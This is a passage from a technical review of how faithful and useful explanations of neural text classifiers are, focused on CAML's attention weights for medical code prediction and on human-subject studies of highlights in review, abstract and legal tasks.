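| Logistic regression on single words | 0.272 | 0.533 |
| Recurrent network | 0.417 | 0.549 |
| Convolution with max-pooling | 0.419 | 0.625 |
| CAML | 0.539 | 0.614 |
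| DR-CAML | 0.529 | 0.633 |

On the full task of 8,922 codes, CAML far outperformed the max-pooling network. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because an automatic search chose 50 filters of width ten for CAML and 500 of width four for the other network. With only 50 codes, CAML's advantage disappeared. Mullenbach and colleagues suggest that CAML's wide filters make it a larger network, which suits larger datasets. But its filters contain 50,000 weights, while the max-pooling network's contain 200,000. A more likely reason is that max-pooling produces one summary vector for all codes, which constrains the network more with 8,922 codes than with 50.

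DR-CAML ("description regularized" CAML) is a variant for rare codes. A second small convolutional network turns the official description of each code into a vector $\mathbf{z}_l$, and training penalises the squared distance between $\mathbf{z}_l$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}_l$. Codes with similar descriptions therefore get similar weights. The penalty applies to $\boldsymbol{\beta}_l$, not $\mathbf{u}_l$, so it only indirectly affects where attention is placed.

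### One physician and 100 codes

To evaluate the explanations, Mullenbach and colleagues randomly sampled 100 predicted codes and used each of four methods to pick a four-word snippet for every code. They showed a physician the snippets with five more words on either side, without naming the methods. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code's presence and could mark some as highly informative.

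For CAML, the snippet came from the position with the highest attention weight. For logistic regression, it was the run of four words with the largest sum of coefficients. For the max-pooling network, each position's score was the sum of the final-layer weights of all filters that had their maximum there. The last method searched the summary for the four words most similar to the code's official description, giving rare words more weight, and used no classifier.

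| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Max-pooling network | 36 | 13 |

The description search did as well as attention, with two more informative snippets and two fewer highly informative ones. Mullenbach and colleagues gave it what they call an "unfair" advantage by removing cases in which no run of words resembled the description at all, which happened for about 12% of pairs of notes and codes in the test set. With 100 codes and one physician, even CAML's lead of ten snippets over the max-pooling network could be due to chance.

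The method for the max-pooling network was also weaker than it needed to be, because it added up the final-layer weights without multiplying them by the pooled scores. A filter that barely responded to the text counted as much as one that matched strongly, so the explanations could include the accidental n-grams that Jacovi and colleagues had warned about.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, later tried to reproduce the counts. They obtained the physician's marks, but the file did not record which method had produced each snippet, so they rebuilt the methods and assigned each snippet to the ones that scored it highest. In this reconstruction, CAML had 54 informative snippets, the description search 48, the max-pooling network 46 and logistic regression 43. The order of the top two therefore depends on details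 of the procedure.

The test measures plausibility, because the physician judged whether a passage supported a code, not whether the network had used it. The description search never ran CAML, so its snippets cannot show what CAML relied on, yet they scored about as well as those chosen by CAML's attention weights.

The examples show how the methods fail. For "foreign body in main bronchus", CAML picked a passage about a large mucus plug, which the physician marked as highly informative. The description search picked a sentence about medication to "help your body maintain your blood pressure", presumably because of the word "body". For "systolic heart failure", CAML picked a passage about a leaking heart valve, which the physician did not select, while logistic regression found "systolic dysfunction", which he marked as highly informative.

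### From ten-word windows to four-word snippets

Each of CAML's attention weights belongs to a window of ten words, but each snippet had a four-word core. Mullenbach and colleagues chose four words to imitate the span a human reader would probably pick. They write that they took the maximum of the attention weights, but do not explain how a ten-word window became a four-word core. Wood-Doughty and colleagues, who used the released code, describe the rule as taking the four-word run with the highest average importance. For CAML, this would mean averaging the weights of four neighbouring positions and treating each weight as if it belonged to one word.

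Four neighbouring windows of ten words cover 13 words in total. The padding at both ends suggests that each weight is assigned to the word near the middle of its window. In that case, the 14 words the physician saw, a core of four with five words of context on either side, included all 13. If each weight were instead assigned to the first word of its window, the display would have missed the last four words. The mismatch between the four core words and the 13 words behind their weights probably did little harm in the physician's test, but it would matter in a display that highlighted only the core.

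### A linear copy of DR-CAML

Wood-Doughty and colleagues proposed replacing attention as the explanation. They trained a simple "student" model to copy the outputs of a trained "teacher", a technique known as knowledge distillation. For each code, the student is a linear model that predicts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the words in the summary, ignoring their order. The explanation is the run of four words with the highest average coefficient. The three teachers were a convolutional network (DR-CAML), a recurrent network and a transformer.

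Wood-Doughty and colleagues measured the student's faithfulness by comparing its outputs with those of its teacher, DR-CAML, on new summaries. The rank correlation between the student's and DR-CAML's probabilities was 0.794, compared with 0.036 for a logistic regression trained on the true codes. But when they turned the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions with a cut-off of 0.5, the micro-F1 between student and teacher was only 0.416, not far above the logistic regression's 0.353. The student seems to rank codes much as DR-CAML does but to disagree with many of its assignments, although a different cut-off might have improved agreement. They recommend checking that the two models agree on a prediction before using the student to explain it.

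Even if the two models produced identical outputs, they could compute them differently. The student gives each word the same coefficient wherever it occurs, while DR-CAML scores windows of ten words, so it can treat "no pneumonia" differently from "pneumonia".

To measure plausibility without a new physician, Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a classifier on the earlier physician's marks to predict whether that physician would have called a snippet informative. It labeled 52 of the student's 99 snippets informative, compared with 48 for DR-CAML, 44 for CAML and 38 for the description search. But the classifier was right only 67.2% of the time, while always answering "not informative" would have been right about 55% of the time. The 95% intervals overlap so much that Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the methods essentially indistinguishable.

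Their examples are more informative than the counts. For "calculus of kidney", meaning kidney stones, DR-CAML's attention selected a standard discharge instruction to call the office if certain symptoms develop. Either DR-CAML relied on this boilerplate, or the passage had a high attention weight but contributed little. Multiplying the weight by $s_{l,n}$ would help distinguish these two explanations.

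### Attention against evidence marked by coders

Later researchers could compare explanations with annotated text. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published MDACE, in which professional coders assigned new codes to 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III and marked the words that justified each code. According to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025), one team marked enough evidence to support each code, while another marked all the evidence in a subset of the documents. The marked spans averaged about two words.

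The two teams agreed less than one might expect. Beckh and colleagues found 331 cases in which both teams had assigned the same code to the same note. The sufficient evidence was a strict subset of the complete evidence in only 55 of these cases, though that count may exclude cases in which the teams marked identical words.

Edin and colleagues used the sufficient evidence to compare attention with other scores. Their network was a transformer with a separate set of attention weights for each code on top, much as in CAML. They trained it ten times from different random starting points and tested the explanations on 61 summaries. They also proposed a new score, AttInGrad, which multiplies the attention weight by the length of the product of gradient and word vector:

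$$\alpha_{l,n} \left\| \mathbf{x}_n \odot \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial \mathbf{x}_n} \right\|_2 ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The table gives results for the network without special training. "Overlap" is the F1 score between the highlighted and the marked tokens (words or parts of words), with its standard deviation over the ten runs. "Empty" is the share of explanations in which no token scored high enough to be highlighted. The last two columns use versions of comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better).

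| Score | Overlap | Empty | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Attention weight × its gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 16.0% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × vector, length | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Attention did better here than the earlier erasure tests would suggest. It outperformed the gradient-based scores on overlap and comprehensiveness but did worse on sufficiency. The product of attention weight and gradient, which had been the most efficient ranking in the earlier tests, had no clear advantage. This may be partly because Edin and colleagues discard the sign of the gradient.

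The attention weights also varied much more between training runs than the product of gradient and vector did. Edin and colleagues traced this to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens made up 32.2% of the test text but 5.8% of the marked evidence, and the runs that put more attention on them had clearly worse explanations. This is probably because a transformer can store information about a diagnosis at the position of a comma, and training doesn't determine which position it uses. Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised the overlap of attention from 36.5 to 40.2 and of AttInGrad from 41.5 to 42.4. More than half of AttInGrad's advantage over attention therefore came from giving less weight to punctuation and similar tokens.

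This fault should be much smaller in CAML because Mullenbach and colleagues removed all tokens without letters before training, and each position can only hold information from its own ten-word window. So the size of AttInGrad's gain does not carry over to convolutional networks, which Edin and colleagues did not test. In CAML, the gradient for a word already contains the attention weights of the windows that contain it, so AttInGrad would count attention twice. The product $\alpha_{l,n} s_{l,n}$ would be the more natural choice.

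Following Cheng and colleagues, Edin and colleagues also trained a version of the network to place its attention on the marked evidence. The attention weights' overlap with that evidence rose from 36.6 to 42.2, but their sufficiency worsened from 0.29 to 0.42. Gradient-based explanations of the same network hardly improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that this training corrects the attention weights more than it changes the features the network relies on. Sufficiency is hard to compare between models, as the previous section explained, but the results are consistent with the attention weights becoming more plausible as an explanation without becoming more faithful.

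Beckh and colleagues examined the best of these transformers from a user's point of view, again with AttInGrad. In roughly 80% of cases, the better network highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked. Two of the researchers then read the highlights that had missed the marked tokens entirely and judged that about half meant the same thing as those tokens, often because the network had highlighted another mention of the same disease. An overlap of around 40 therefore understates how often a highlight leads to a relevant passage. These figures do not apply to CAML, but the measure has the same weakness there because the problem lies in the annotations. If coders mark only one mention of hypertension, any method that highlights another mention scores lower.

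### A direct test of CAML's attention weights

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested CAML, the recurrent network LAAT and the transformer PLM-ICD. All three use separate attention weights for each code. To test faithfulness, they kept only the words with the most attention, or removed them, and measured the change in precision, the share of the top five or eight suggested codes that were correct.

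Keeping only the most attended words, a test of sufficiency, hurt CAML more than LAAT or PLM-ICD on three of four datasets. PLM-ICD lost 10% to 25% of its precision when it kept just 200 tokens, or 11% to 16% of the text. Removing the most attended words, a test of comprehensiveness, hurt LAAT the most, and on the older MIMIC-III data it hurt CAML more than PLM-ICD. CAML's weights therefore rank last on sufficiency and in the middle on comprehensiveness.

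The sufficiency test is probably unfair to CAML. It assigns each weight to one word, but each filter scored a window of ten. Keeping that word and deleting its neighbours destroys the window the weight was based on, even if the weight was exactly right. Keeping whole windows would have been a better test for a convolutional network. Precision also depends on the true codes, so it measures whether the predictions stayed correct rather than whether they stayed the same. Li and colleagues tested only attention for faithfulness, so their results don't show whether another score would explain CAML better.

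Li and colleagues criticise MDACE as a test of plausibility because its coders assigned codes from scratch. On average, only 37% of a document's codes matched those in MIMIC-III, on which the classifiers train. Li and colleagues therefore built a new collection of 150 summaries from the more recent MIMIC-IV, in which an annotator with a medical degree marked evidence for the existing codes. It has about 36 evidence spans per summary, compared with 14 in MDACE, and its spans are longer. A second annotator checked part of the work, and the two reached a token-level F1 of 53.3, a rough guide to how well any method could do.

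| Source of the highlighted words | Token overlap (F1) |
|---|---|
| CAML, 200 most attended | 3.1 |
| PLM-ICD, 200 most attended | 4.3 |
| LAAT, 200 most attended | 5.0 |
| Disease names linked to codes | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2-Flash | 30.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that attention-based rationales do not align with human explanations, but selecting 200 tokens makes these rationales look worse than they are. The annotators marked about 13 tokens per code on average, so a selection of 200 that contained all 13 would score only about 12. CAML still scores well below that, but the large gap between it and Gemini, a Google language model that chose its own number of words, is partly due to the 200-token selection.

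Gemini's success must be interpreted in the same way as that of the 2018 description search. Li and colleagues gave Gemini a summary and a code and asked for the relevant passages. It had no access to CAML or PLM-ICD, so its answer explains why the code fits the text but not why a classifier suggested it.

### What a coder needs from an explanation

A coder who reviews a suggestion mainly has to decide whether the record supports the code, and the highlight shows where to look. Beckh and colleagues assume that guiding the coder to the right part of the text is often enough. They recommend highlighting whole words, since a fragment such as "pirin" from "aspirin" means little. CAML's ten-word windows suit this use quite well. Faithfulness to the network matters less here because the coder checks the code against the record. A description search or a language model may find the passage just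 as well.

However, a span alone often does not justify a code. In one MDACE case, the evidence for a history of nicotine dependence is just "in the distant past", which justifies nothing without the words around it. Beckh and colleagues also found drugs among the highlights, such as acyclovir for shingles. A drug makes a diagnosis more likely, but it may have other uses. Some codes depend on what the record does not contain, for example "type 2 diabetes mellitus without complications". Highlighting "diabetes" supports part of that code, but confirming that there are no complications requires reading the whole record.

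Coders must also choose between similar codes. Li and colleagues describe a record in which one dataset links the word "fall" to repeated falls, while MIMIC-IV has the code for a fall from slipping or tripping. Highlighting "fall" would look right for either code. The coder needs to know what favours one code over the other, which a developer could compute in CAML by subtracting one code's product from the other's at each window.

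Explanations are needed most when the suggested code is wrong, but that is where there is the least evidence of how good they are. Beckh and colleagues point out that evaluations on MDACE cover codes that belong to the record, whether or not the network predicted them. A wrongly suggested code has no marked evidence, so its explanation isn't scored. Errors in the training data add to the problem. In the collection by Li and colleagues, the annotator could find no supporting text for about 8% of the codes attached to the summaries, mostly because of mistakes in the original coding.

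Edin and colleagues warn that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may persuade a coder to accept an incorrect code. If DR-CAML really had suggested kidney stones because of a standard discharge instruction, highlighting that instruction would look absurd and give the coder good reason to distrust the suggestion. A method that searches for the most convincing passage would hide the real basis for the suggestion.

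## Experiments with people who read the explanations

The physician in the CAML study only rated snippets. Other researchers have given people explanations along with a task that has a right answer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did this in 2019 for convolutional classifiers, comparing nine explanation methods. They did not test attention weights because the networks used max-pooling and had no attention layer.

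### Three tasks with a convolutional network

The networks had 50 filters of each width (2, 3 and 4 words) and a hidden layer after pooling. One set classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified abstracts of scientific papers as computer science, mathematics or physics. For each text, people saw up to three words or n-grams that an explanation method had picked as evidence.

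In the first task, people tried to identify the better of two networks. They saw the same text twice, each time with one network's evidence highlighted, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. Both networks had predicted the same class, so only the highlights differed. For reviews, the weaker network was trained for one epoch instead of eight (F1 0.81 against 0.90). For abstracts, it was trained only on narrow subfields, such as quantum physics to represent all of physics (F1 0.85 against 0.94).

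The second task used predictions with a probability above 0.9. People saw the fragments without the text and guessed the text's class. An answer counted as right if it matched the network's prediction, even when the network was wrong. The third task used uncertain predictions, with a probability below 0.7. People saw the class probabilities and the evidence for and against the predicted class, and had to identify the true class without seeing the text.

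People earned 1 point for a right answer if they were confident and 0.5 if they were not, and they lost the same amounts for wrong answers. In the first two tasks, they could also state no preference, for zero points. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of which the networks had misclassified. The questions about reviews went to 367 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and three people answered each question. The questions about abstracts went to 121 graduates and postgraduate students, and one person answered each question.

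### Grad-CAM-Text and extracted decision trees

The nine methods included random words, random n-grams, LIME and LRP. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP, propagates back through the network the difference between the output for the text and the output for a reference input, here all-zero vectors. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni added two methods of their own for convolutional text classifiers with a hidden layer.

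Grad-CAM-Text adapts a method for image networks. For class $c$ and filter $j$ it multiplies the pooled score $p_j$ by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that score, and sets the result to zero if the gradient is negative:

$$E_{cj} = \max\left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial p_j},\, 0 \right) p_j .$$

Each word's score is then the sum of $E_{cj}$ over all filters whose selected n-gram contains it. The method ranks the selected n-grams by the total score of their words and shows the highest-ranked ones that do not overlap. To find counter-evidence, it keeps the negative gradients instead.

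In the toy review "the film is not good", filter 1 has a pooled score of 3 and a gradient of 1 for "negative", so "is", "not" and "good" each receive 3, even though the zero vector for "is" contributed nothing. Filter 2 selected the same phrase and has a negative gradient, so "is not good" is also the counter-evidence. Adding up word scores also favours long n-grams. In an example from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, all six Grad-CAM-Text fragments have the maximum length of four, counting punctuation.

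The other method replaces the layers after pooling with a decision tree, a series of checks on whether a pooled score exceeds a threshold. An algorithm builds the tree from the pooled scores of many texts and the classes the network assigned them. The method also assigns each filter to the class whose logit correlates most strongly with the filter's score over the training set. To explain a prediction, the method follows the text through the tree for the predicted class and collects the n-grams that pass a threshold. An n-gram is evidence if its filter belongs to the predicted class and counter-evidence otherwise.

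The explanation describes the tree, which does not always agree with the network. For the better networks, the trees matched the networks' predictions with an F1 of 0.85 on reviews and 0.89 on abstracts. Each tree for the reviews had more than 5,500 nodes, too many for anyone to read it as a summary of the network.

### Convincing fragments, few better decisions

The table gives average scores for reviews and abstracts, in that order. The possible range is −1 to 1.

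| Method | Pick the better network | Guess the prediction | Find the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 / −0.03 | 0.13 / 0.26 | −0.02 / −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
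| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.26 | −0.03 / −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

On reviews, people could not tell the better network from the worse one with any method, and they hardly agreed with one another. On abstracts, LRP and DeepLIFT with n-grams helped somewhat when both networks were right (0.24 and 0.22), but no method clearly helped when both were wrong. People also tended to choose whichever network had more text highlighted, which put the decision trees at a disadvantage because the better network's tree usually produced fewer fragments. Some people penalised fragments that ran across the end of a sentence. The failure on reviews may not be due entirely to the methods. A network that has trained too briefly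 may rely on much the same words as a better one, and faithful explanations of the two would then look alike.

LIME did best at conveying the prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this is because it picks words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class, and in an accurate network such words usually relate to that class. LRP and DeepLIFT did better with n-grams than with single words, so the researchers recommend showing these methods' words in context.

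These scores are a poor measure of faithfulness. In one example, LRP's top words for a positive verdict were "are", "not" and "6". If those words drove the prediction, LRP's explanation was faithful, but readers could not have inferred the prediction from it. Conversely, a program that printed "excellent" for every positive prediction and "terrible" for every negative one would score almost perfectly without examining the network. LIME scored 0.64 even on texts that the network had confidently misclassified, so its fragments made the wrong class seem correct. This could help a developer find faults, but a user who relied on the fragments would accept the error.

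The third task comes closest to a real decision, and most scores on it are near zero. Half the predictions were wrong, so anyone who always followed the network would score about zero. People apparently did this often. On reviews, with random words as explanations, they averaged 0.53 when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong. With LIME, the averages were 0.50 and −0.45.

LRP with n-grams had the best result on abstracts, 0.17. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a computer science abstract that the network classified as physics. The evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", which showed that the abstract was really about computer science. Overall, though, LRP's n-grams did not help people catch mistakes. On misclassified abstracts they averaged −0.26, about the same as random n-grams (−0.25). The gain came from abstracts that the network had classified correctly,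 where LRP's n-grams confirmed the prediction and averaged 0.60, against 0.29 for random ones.

### Switching off filters

People did better when they judged the parts of a network instead of its individual predictions. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained convolutional networks with only 30 filters and no hidden layer, so each filter favoured the same class in every text. For each filter, they drew a word cloud of the n-grams that max-pooling had selected in the training texts, with higher-scoring n-grams in larger type. Ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each cloud and said which class it fitted. This experiment did not involve attention either.

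The first experiment tested whether the clouds describe the filters. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on just 500 Yelp reviews, so that some filters would be poor. They ranked the filters by how well people's answers matched the class each filter supported, switched off groups of ten, and retrained the final layer. They did the same with the 30 units of a BiLSTM, using two clouds per unit. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over three networks.

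| Switched off | Convolutional | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.732 | 0.799 |
| Best-rated ten | 0.676 | 0.798 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Worst-rated ten | 0.743 | 0.793 |
| Best and middle ten | 0.599 | 0.763 |

For the convolutional network, the ratings predicted how much removing filters would hurt performance. Removing the worst-rated filters even seemed to improve it, though the gain was small compared with the variation between networks, and doing the same on a second dataset lowered the score slightly (from 0.829 to 0.821). For the BiLSTM, removing the best-rated units made no difference. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds did not describe the recurrent units accurately, and the small losses overall suggest that the units duplicated one another. A convolutional filter is easier to show to people because its score depends on a short phrase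 that can be printed.

In later experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues switched off every filter for which the majority vote disagreed with the network's own weights. They tested two networks that had learned gender biases, one that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses and one that identified abusive posts. To measure the biases, they took the difference between the overall false-positive rate and the rate for texts that mention men, and added the same difference for women. They did the same for false negatives. A sum of zero would mean equal error rates.

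| Network | Filters off | F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| After the crowd's vote | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| After removing all gendered filters | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive or not, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| After the crowd's vote | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| After removing all gendered filters | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

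The crowd's vote reduced the bias in the first network but increased it in the second. Many filters responded to phrases that were both gendered and relevant, such as "she supervises nursing students" or "these girls are terrible". The word clouds for these filters showed the gender words, but workers were asked to match each cloud to a class, which they reasonably did, so the filters stayed. With a dozen others gone, the retrained layer may have relied more on the gendered filters that remained. A single annotator then switched off every filter whose prominent phrases contained gender words, which brought both gaps below their original values but lowered F1 somewhat.

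The method also helped with a network that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The network had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Switching off about 14 filters lowered F1 on similar posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on web pages about religion from 0.731 to 0.799.

An explanation of the whole model can thus let people without technical training repair it, at least when it has 30 filters. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT has 768 units before its final layer, and that when a filter detects both a useful and a harmful pattern, neither keeping nor disabling it is a good choice. Since they retrained the final layer each time, the results apply to a modified network.

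### Guessing what a model will answer

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested whether automatic scores predict how useful an explanation is to people. Crowd workers saw a whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the model's output, whether or not that output was correct. The model was a feedforward network without convolution, and the study did not test attention as an explanation method. More than 400 workers took part for each dataset, one of movie reviews and the other of the newsgroup posts on Christianity and atheism.

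With random highlights, workers guessed the model's output correctly for 52% of the reviews. They reached 87% with leave-one-out scores and 85% with gradients or a well-sampled LIME. On the posts, the range was narrower, from 62% to 79%. The cases where the model was wrong are the most informative, because workers can't succeed by classifying the text themselves. When the model had classified a positive review as negative, workers guessed its output correctly 36% of the time with ten random highlights and 73% with ten gradient highlights.

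Workers' confidence in those two cases was almost the same, 3.53 and 3.59 on a five-point scale. Good highlights doubled their accuracy without making them noticeably more confident, and workers with useless highlights did not realise how badly they were doing. Confidence in a guess differs from trust in a model, but the result suggests that asking people how they feel about an explanation is a poor substitute for testing how well they perform with it.

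Nguyen compared the workers' accuracy with the erasure measure AOPC and found correlations she calls moderate. For reviews, they were 0.29 and 0.37 where the model was wrong and about 0.15 where it was right. For one group of correctly classified posts, the correlation was negative (−0.16). An erasure score therefore only weakly predicts whether a reader will understand a particular explanation.

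Some explanations with good erasure scores failed because the model had learned odd associations, such as linking "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. When a method highlighted those names, most workers guessed "negative". In another case, the model classified an email from the atheism group as Christian because of words like "thank", "seminary" and "question". Readers could not have known that these words were more common in the Christian group. Nguyen suggests adding the evidence for the other class, or showing how often each word occurs in each class.

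If people predict a model's output better with an explanation than without one, the explanation has conveyed information about that output, which is more than a rating of how sensible it looks would show. But the program that prints "excellent" or "terrible" would also pass this test, because it can reveal the answer. A stricter test would ask people to predict the output for an input whose answer the explanation has not revealed. For the toy review, one could highlight "not" and ask what the network would answer if "not" were missing. A reader whose explanation only encoded the original label would have no basis for an answer. The first *FIND* experiment comes closest to this test, since people's ratings of the word clouds predicted what happened when the researchers changed the network.

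### Attention weights shown to readers

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) tested attention in a convolutional classifier. Their network encodes each sentence of a movie review separately, then averages the sentence vectors using attention weights. Each weight therefore applies to one sentence, which avoids the mixing between positions that complicates word-level attention. Mechanical Turk workers saw two copies of a review, each with three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification.

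Workers preferred the sentences with the most attention to random ones in 57% of 166 reviews, preferred the random ones in 16%, and found the two equal in the rest. A second network learned its sentence weights from passages that people had marked as reasons. Workers preferred its highlights in 43% of reviews and those of ordinary attention in 20%. Ordinary attention often highlighted sentences about the plot. For one negative review, its top-ranked sentence described three men dealing drugs to raise money, while the other network's was a complaint about obvious jokes.

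Strout and colleagues showed workers only reviews that both networks had classified correctly, and the workers judged how well the highlights supported the verdict. The experiment therefore measured plausibility, and the plot sentence may still have been exactly what the network used. In the few reviews that both networks misclassified, the network trained on human reasons tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong answer, whereas the one with ordinary attention highlighted more sentences that supported the right answer. Strout and colleagues consider this sample too small to support a conclusion. If the same pattern appeared in a larger sample, the highlights that people preferred would also be more likely to mislead them when the network was wrong.

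### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers can also compare a model's highlights with words that people have marked or looked at, which takes fewer resources than running an experiment. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) describes similarity to human explanations as the typical way to evaluate machine explanations. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, built a benchmark from such annotations for texts and images. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared attention in sentiment classification with eye-tracking data. With a window of four words, attention and readers shared about 50% of the words in one dataset and 40% in another, which was more than the overlap between attention and random values.

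Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni argue that a good explanation method may still fail to match human highlights, because the model may be inaccurate or may reach its decisions differently from people. A match does not show that the explanation is correct either, because people will mark "waste" in a negative review even if the classifier relied on "film". An overlap of 50% with readers' eye movements therefore shows only that attention often falls on words that people look at.

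### Attention highlights and legal decisions

People making decisions may not need highlights to be faithful, as long as they help. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2020) tested whether highlights help, using an attention network that predicted the outcomes of legal cases. They highlighted the case text according to the attention weights and gave it to 61 people. The highlights did not demonstrably make their decisions faster or more accurate. With 61 people, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there was evidently no large one.

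*Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) later described that attempt as ineffective for decision support. Branting argues that explanations for judges and litigants have to use legally meaningful concepts or the facts of the case. For example, in a dispute over a web address, a useful explanation would be that the address contains the complainant's entire trademark. With a highlighted passage, the reader still has to work out which legal requirement it bears on. Branting instead proposes a model that first predicts such facts from the text and then derives the outcome from them.

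Attention highlights did save time in another legal task. In *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), people checked machine-written summaries of legal documents significantly faster when highlights based on attention scores showed where a summary had come from. Highlights from a second method brought no significant gain. Checking a summary mainly means finding the matching source passages, but a person deciding a case also needs to know how those passages bear on the outcome, which attention weights do not show.
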